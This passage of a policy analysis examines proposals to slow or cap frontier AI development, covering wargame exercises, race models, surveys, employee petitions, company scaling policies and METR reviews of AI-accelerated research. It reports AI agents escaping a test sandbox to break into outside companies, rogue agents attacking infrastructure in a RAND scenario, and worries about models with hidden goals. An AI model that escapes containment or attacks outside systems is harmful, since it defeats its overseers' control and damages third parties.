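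Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to secret government data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

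These exercises are better for learning players' reasons than for measuring how often they choose restraint. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have run each scenario enough times.

In another of RAND's scenarios, AI agents that nobody controls spread through computer networks and attack infrastructure. In the four sessions that Smith and colleagues report on, the players' priorities were to find out who was behind the attack, analyse the AI quickly, make infrastructure more resilient, and have a plan for shutting down compromised systems. These are all ways of coping with dangerous AI after it exists, as might be expected from exercises designed to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises.

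*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. A cap adopted at that point could only prevent later viruses, because the first would already be spreading.

International agreement may also take too long once a crisis has started. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises negotiated with each other too slowly and had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

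### How the results compare with the formal models

Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that when danger is in a middle range, both racing and pacing can last. The experiment had a similar structure at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. For players who never change their approach, mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both equilibria at any maximum risk between about 52% and 92%. This may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. The increase made mutual Unsafe much worse for both players, but a player whose opponent chose Unsafe still had no reason to choose Safe.

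Different pairs settled on different equilibria. In pairs where the winner often chose Unsafe, the loser tended to as well, and this link grew stronger as the maximum risk rose. This pattern would be expected if some pairs drifted towards caution and others towards racing.

In the same model, companies that can see each other's progress can sustain pacing by threatening to race if a rival does. The players in the experiment could see each other's choices, progress and risk, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. The threat of retaliation was weaker for them because they had about nine rounds and one large prize at the end, while the model's companies compete indefinitely and lose future profits if cooperation breaks down. The result therefore doesn't refute the model, but it does suggest that transparency without communication or an agreement may not be enough to sustain pacing.

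The proposal that states could restrain each other by threatening sabotage assumes that the threat alone would usually be enough. In some sessions of Intelligence Rising, players went as far as military action.

The RAND exercises fit the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state's choice depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be compared with losing the race. Players who were more afraid of a loss of control were more willing to make a deal with China. In the model, restraint also depends on what the rival does, but in RAND's format no Chinese team could accept or reject an offer. The American players also disagreed about the danger, whereas most of the models treat a state as a single actor with a single estimate. A real government with such a disagreement would have to settle it before it could offer a rival anything.

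## What experts, AI employees and the public say

People who worry about AI also disagree about what to do outside role-playing games. In a 2024 survey, experts rated audits and incident reports highest, rather than limits on capability. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have since asked for a way to slow AI development later. Most Americans think AI is already developing too fast, and majorities support several quite different policies for slowing it down.

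### What experts think of capability restrictions

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 specialists to rate 27 safety measures for developers of the largest models. Of the 76 who completed the survey, 29 specialised in AI safety. The others worked on critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only six of the 76 were from industry.

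The experts said how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, mass-casualty weapons, and bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

One of the 27 measures was "capability restrictions", which Uuk and colleagues defined as restricting risky abilities of models already in use, such as setting themselves new goals or browsing the web. Such restrictions are often settings rather than a cap on capability. An earlier list of 37 measures included one closer to a broad cap, under which developers would increase the compute for their largest models only in small steps, for example by no more than a factor of three at a time. Uuk and colleagues dropped that measure before the main survey, so the experts never rated a direct limit on how capable the next model could be.

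Experts thought capability restrictions could work against mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but some expected them to do less about bias or harm to democracy. Restrictions were not among the survey's eight priority measures. Uuk and colleagues chose those measures partly by how strongly experts agreed on them across all four risks, which counts against a measure that helps mainly with two. Restrictions could therefore miss the list even if experts thought them very useful against pandemics.

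Several experts doubted that restrictions were feasible, because companies have economic incentives to keep the abilities and it is hard to isolate one ability from the rest. The filtering experiments suggest that hacking is much harder to isolate than virology. Several also warned that restrictions could drive development underground, or that skilled programmers could get around them. That is more plausible for small specialised models than for frontier models.

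The list did include "intolerable risk thresholds", where a regulator or other outside body sets a capability threshold and a company that crosses it must immediately stop development and deployment. Between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that this would work. But several doubted that companies facing competition would really stop.

Uuk and colleagues told the experts who rated the measures to assume that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The survey therefore shows what experts think would work if the main barriers to a cap were gone. It doesn't show whether they want any of the measures, since someone can think a halt would be effective and still oppose it because of its drawbacks.

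### Three public statements

Since 2023, three widely signed statements have called for some form of limit on AI development or for the means to impose one.

| | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | *Statement on Superintelligence* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop tools for slowing AI development |
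| When the limit would end | After at least six months | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | The statement requests no limit |
| Signatures | 31,810 | At least 71,390 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Who could sign | Anyone | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause by all the main developers, and a government moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Researchers would use the time to write shared safety rules. The Decoder reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at DeepMind.

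Six months is short enough for a company to plan around, but nobody could promise that the safety rules would be ready by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, by contrast, sets no end date. It would prohibit AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks until two conditions are met, however long that takes. The prohibition would be permanent if nobody worked out how to control such a system, and supporters would say this is intended.

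According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. One of the institute's pages lists 71,390 signatories and another lists 134,015.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI employees asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including the technology and institutions this would require. They didn't ask for a limit, which let them avoid the question of when one would end. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause." The employees worry about recursive self-improvement, and they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally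 slow".

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this restraint because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether a slowdown is necessary now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter understates the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. Both are probably right, since a blunter letter would have been clearer about the risk but would have had fewer signatures from inside the companies.

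### Who signed and who did not

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. These four American companies employed 98% of the signatories, so the list is very weak evidence about what Chinese developers think. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By early August there were more than 1,300, according to Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

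Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement. The most prominent signatories from OpenAI were its chief scientist and chief research officer, although the company endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the AI company Musk founded, was conspicuously absent, according to thezvi.

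Most employees of the represented companies did not sign either. A count quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The signatories are a minority, though an unusually senior one. Those who didn't sign may disagree, but they may also worry about their jobs or not have seen the statement in its first day, so the percentages don't measure how many AI researchers agree with it.

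### What employees say about their motives

Seventy signatories added public comments, and about 20 of them mention a race or competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thinks competition makes companies minimise their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders see an uncomfortably high chance of things going terribly wrong. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the current pace dangerous yet but has seen it pressure companies to cut corners. Stephanie Chan of Google cites antitrust law as another obstacle.

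China comes up much less often in the 70 comments than it does in Washington. Three name it, and only one treats it as the main problem. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expects coordination between American companies to be feasible and possibly straightforward, but fears that a race with China will lead both sides to take terrible risks. Michael Thiessen of Google thinks China wants to cooperate on safety and that the United States should accept the offer.

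Xerxes Dotiwalla, a signatory who works on AI safety at Google, says researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so "when it matters", and wants the option of a coordinated slowdown until they can. Ethan Perez, a signatory who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says safety teams already have to rush every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually face problems that take longer to solve.

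The same gap makes some people fear that a slowdown would never end. An OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy signed, but promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" and warned against a bureaucracy that sets conditions nobody can meet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt seemed better than a sudden one in a crisis.

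Some signed to change what others expect. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argues that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at every company can see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a similar reason. This reasoning fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies may race only because each expects the others to. Public signatures could shift that expectation a little, though a company would learn more from seeing a rival slow down.

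The comments don't fully explain why companies race. Few mention money, although Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Most commenters gave their names and employers, so they had good reason not to blame their own companies' ambitions. Competition is also a convenient explanation because it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody in particular is to blame. Still, Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early and most compute-intensive stage of training at Anthropic, is among those who want the ability to slow down, and a company that adopted a cap would need people in his job to carry it out.

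### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, conducted in May, 71% said AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

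Opinion may have changed less than these numbers suggest. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 48.9% said AI was moving too fast and 18.6% chose "not sure". Excluding those who were unsure, 60% thought AI was moving too fast in 2023, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll three years later.

Many US adults also say they support a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that, of 1,509 US adults surveyed, 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on developing AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". In another 2025 poll, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe.

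Support for the two pauses is almost the same, but the policies are very different. Congress could end the first by passing a law, while the second could last for decades because nobody yet knows how to provide the proof required to end it. The polls used different samples and wording, so they can't show how much an end date affects support, but many respondents probably weren't thinking about how long a pause would last.

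People also support policies that are hard to reconcile. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Since 64% wanted an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", so people clearly tend to prefer caution, though it's unclear which policy they prefer.

People tend to choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, found majority support for measures to make deployment safe, rather than a ban or no restrictions. A company could satisfy most of those voters with better safeguards, but only if it had safeguards that worked.

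Wording can also change the result. After the 2023 letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause. Another pollster, Rethink Priorities, found 51% support when it told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, rather than more than 1,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI* cites both results and found less support for a pause among the Chinese students it surveyed. Students at elite universities are not typical of China, but the result gives no sign of stronger public pressure for a pause there.

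### Whether mentioning China changes the answer

In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats.

A year earlier, the same polling company had found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. They want both safety and the lead, but pick safety if they can't have both. But "stricter rules" could mean anything from compulsory testing to a cap.

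Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults. 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. But 36% thought China was already more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, although the US has far more computing power. People who think the US has already lost its lead may not mind risking it, so some of those who answered Swartz's question may have felt they were sacrificing little.

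An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, shows that a warning about China can increase support for developing AI quickly. It asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The second time, 33% preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible, which the project describes as a 14% increase (from 19%, if it means percentage points). Two thirds still didn't choose speed. Respondents may have changed their answers partly because the pollster had just told them what to worry about. A better test would mention China to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

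The same poll found that 74% of Americans did not trust China's ruling party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Voters might therefore support a joint slowdown in principle but reject a treaty unless it came with convincing verification.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment on messages about a US-China arms race, and concludes that warning people about the dangers requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Pollsters who ask about a pause rarely explain those trade-offs.

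### From support to action

Roussel and colleagues note that rising concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy. For example, half or more of Americans supported the six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for, but no frontier developer announced one in response. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later.

People give up nothing by answering a poll, while a real cap would delay products, and perhaps medical treatments, that they want. Voters may also care more about other subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fewer than half said so about competing with China, yet President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of China. The public also doesn't seem to expect its preferences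 to have much effect. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) analysis, half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

Employees have more influence over what companies build, but signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not commit them to build more slowly. The statement is about slowing down together, so someone could sign it and keep training the next model without contradicting it. For the same reason, a signature is poor evidence of what that person would do if the tools existed and a rival refused to use them.

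## What companies' safety policies promise when safeguards are missing

A safety policy can commit a whole company, unlike a public statement, which doesn't commit the employees who sign it to anything. By March 2026, twelve AI companies had published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in 2023, promising not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends mostly on what its competitors do.

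### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea behind these policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model above the threshold would need. It then tests its models as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company halts development until they are.

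In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains that the main goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that can't train its next model without a better filter has a strong reason to build one. He also hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could support the same rule, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can agree to halt at a threshold they never expect a model to reach.

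Such a rule is a conditional capability cap. The cap on our pathogen model might last a few months while engineers finish a filter. But nobody knows what the safeguard against loss of control would be, so a company that reached that threshold would be committed to stopping for an unknown length of time.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. This is the closest the industry has come to a joint promise to cap capability, and it makes no exception for what rivals do. But it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

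### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic broadened a footnoted exception to its safety commitments. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the policy's second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort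 into persuading the US government to regulate.

Other revisions loosened the policy in smaller ways. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the three-month interval had made tests frequent but less thorough. It also replaced its threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own with a checkpoint that triggers further tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.

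Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asks what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company can't change the policy at will, because its board has to approve revisions. Board approval is a real check, but the board is part of the company that made the commitment. The 2024 version also added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, so not every change weakened the policy.

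That threshold soon became difficult to apply. One version of it covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached that level, the company would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic published a new policy without that threshold. Such a large rewrite was probably under way well before the announcement, so the timing is weak evidence of why Anthropic dropped the threshold.

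### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told TIME that stopping training at Anthropic wouldn't help anyone, and that promising to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

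Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological misuse, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and work towards a public list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. For example, a developer whose models reach the threshold for automated research should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals.

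| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards cannot keep risk acceptable | Do not train or deploy | Company leaders decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and publish their reasons |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
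| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay. It covers "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, based on the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic then delays development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

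The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic then delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the appendix also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to a delay.

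Neither commitment to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic cited to justify the change.

If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the second commitment can't apply, because no competitor could make the strong argument. The first can apply, but only while Anthropic is ahead. A company with an eight-month lead would delay for about eight months at most, then continue whether or not anyone had found a safeguard. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead, and to Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

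Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong requirements that it could relax if rivals did not follow. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, both firms may keep racing because each waits for proof that the other has stopped. If every developer copied Anthropic's appendix, they could all be left waiting for evidence from each other.

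In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In its policy, it now states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. This matters for a company that wants to be careful, but competitors cannot rely on it.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He asks how much the company had benefited from people who believed those commitments.

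In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that his writing on if-then commitments had always presented them as a route to government policy and had generally mentioned escape clauses. He had not been hoping companies would pause voluntarily. But he did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, so his writing is weak evidence of what the company meant by them.

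The footnote supports Anthropic's defence because it shows that the promise was never unconditional. But readers who saw only the policy's opening sentence would not have known this, which supports Anthropic's critics. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to say the added danger from its models was small, even when it wasn't. The old thresholds had a similar flaw, because admitting that a model had crossed one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can call a risk unacceptably high and continue anyway, so it has less reason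 to play the risk down.

Anthropic also has less reason to stop. Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would ever pause. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted governments to act. They don't expect a published report to have the same effect, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

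Their case for honesty is persuasive within limits, because a promise that nobody expects a company to keep won't slow its competitors either. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's restraint leads others to show restraint only if its commitment is credible, and a company that could excuse itself whenever a rival was careless was always poorly placed to make a credible commitment.

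### Other companies' rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have policies of the same general kind. The table compares their 2025 versions with Anthropic's July 2026 version. The three companies may have revised their policies since then.

| | If no safeguard is good enough | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No deployment at "High" capability; development halts at "Critical" capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards | May relax its requirements if it announces this, confirms that the risk has changed, and stays more protective than the rival |
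| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No release above a threshold unless a governance body accepts the case that the model is safe | Adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them |
| Meta (February 2025) | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" risk | No explicit clause, but the thresholds cover only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
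| Anthropic (July 2026) | Delay only under the conditions in its appendix | No commitment to delay in a close race with a careless rival |

OpenAI's and Meta's rules come closest to a capability cap because they cover development as well as release. But Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model uniquely enables someone to do harm, such as making a certain weapon, so they may not apply if a competitor has already released a model that can help with the same thing.

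The thresholds for stopping development are also high. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a model that speeds up the development of new model generations fivefold for several months. A model that only doubled the pace of progress would not trigger the rule for halting development.

### November 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic's rate of progress may have doubled in this way.

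Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. A company at double speed would get two successive ninefold increases in one year, or an 81-fold increase.

METR had already warned that Anthropic might overlook this second possibility. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the danger from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. The report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also noted that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

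By August, Anthropic was reporting publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report as less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and an acknowledgement that the company had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

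METR published a broader assessment the same day, after 11 weeks of work. Its staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

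The threshold of 2 lies well inside that range. Even reviewers with unusual access could not measure progress precisely enough to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it, so the decision depended on judgement. METR's reviewers found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it before publication.

A threshold based on overall progress may also react late. By the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), researchers may already be working ten times as fast when the threshold registers a doubling. (Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, the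 work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

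Acting on expectations was the more cautious choice because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the later filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

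Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop. At this level, the company itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for problems, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and get better at finding ways past its own safeguards. It must also publish its progress and have an outside expert review it. These measures could reduce the danger, but they do not limit the next model's capabilities.

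Under the old policy, a similar acceleration would have required stronger safeguards before training or deployment could continue. Anthropic would have had to show that it had them, pause, or publicly invoke its escape clause. It now says it is "evaluating the implications" and will publish more.

Its appendix could still require a delay if Anthropic concluded that it had, or would imminently develop, a highly capable model, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable one. Anthropic's statements in November don't make clear whether it has reached that conclusion. According to the filing, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of its research, which is a good reason to want a delay.

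AI companies have commercial reasons not to want a cap on capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version of the filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

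Secrecy makes joint action even harder. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This precaution is sensible in a race, but Anthropic's second commitment to delay requires strong evidence about every competitor's safety. If competitors redact their reports for the same reason, Anthropic will not get that evidence. An outside reviewer could examine every company's confidential information without passing it on, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to look at its data, and Anthropic decided how much of it the public could see.

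## Cases in which developers held back, and what it cost them

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models or delayed training, going further than they had firmly promised. Each time, the company knew roughly which safeguard was unfinished and expected to finish it within weeks or months. The table compares the three main cases.

| | Claude Mythos | OpenAI's training pause | Anthropic's pre-training delay |
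|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to June 2026 | Summer 2026 | November 2026 to January 2027 or later |
| Risk | Misuse for cyberattacks | Agents attacking outside systems during training and tests | Theft of the model, and misalignment |
| State of the safeguards | Filters not yet reliable enough | Gaps in isolation and monitoring | Below the company's new standard for its next model |
| What the company limited | Access | Timing of training | Timing of training |
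| Length | Nine weeks | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | At least six weeks |
| What rivals did | Released nothing better, by Anthropic's benchmarks | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own | OpenAI and Google kept updating their models |

### Nine weeks of restricted access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so that they could look for flaws in their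 own products before attackers had a similar tool.

This was an access restriction, since the model kept all of its hacking ability.

From the start, Anthropic hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once it had filters that reliably prevented misuse. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it decided that it had them and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that vetted users received Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. The two models differ only in their safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and the programme for vetted organisations had by then grown from about 50 members to roughly 200. The 5.1 versions that followed in September also differ from each other only in their safeguards.

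The restriction seems to have done Anthropic little harm. By the company's own account, the new model outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark, so neither company had overtaken it in those nine weeks. Anthropic did lose nine weeks of general sales. After the release, its filters also blocked some harmless requests, which the company admitted would frustrate users.

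Fortune (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing is weak evidence that the company released the model to impress investors, because it would have wanted to release the model as soon as the filters were ready anyway.

### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

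On 7 August OpenAI gained another reason to slow down when it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Its 2025 policy requires it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

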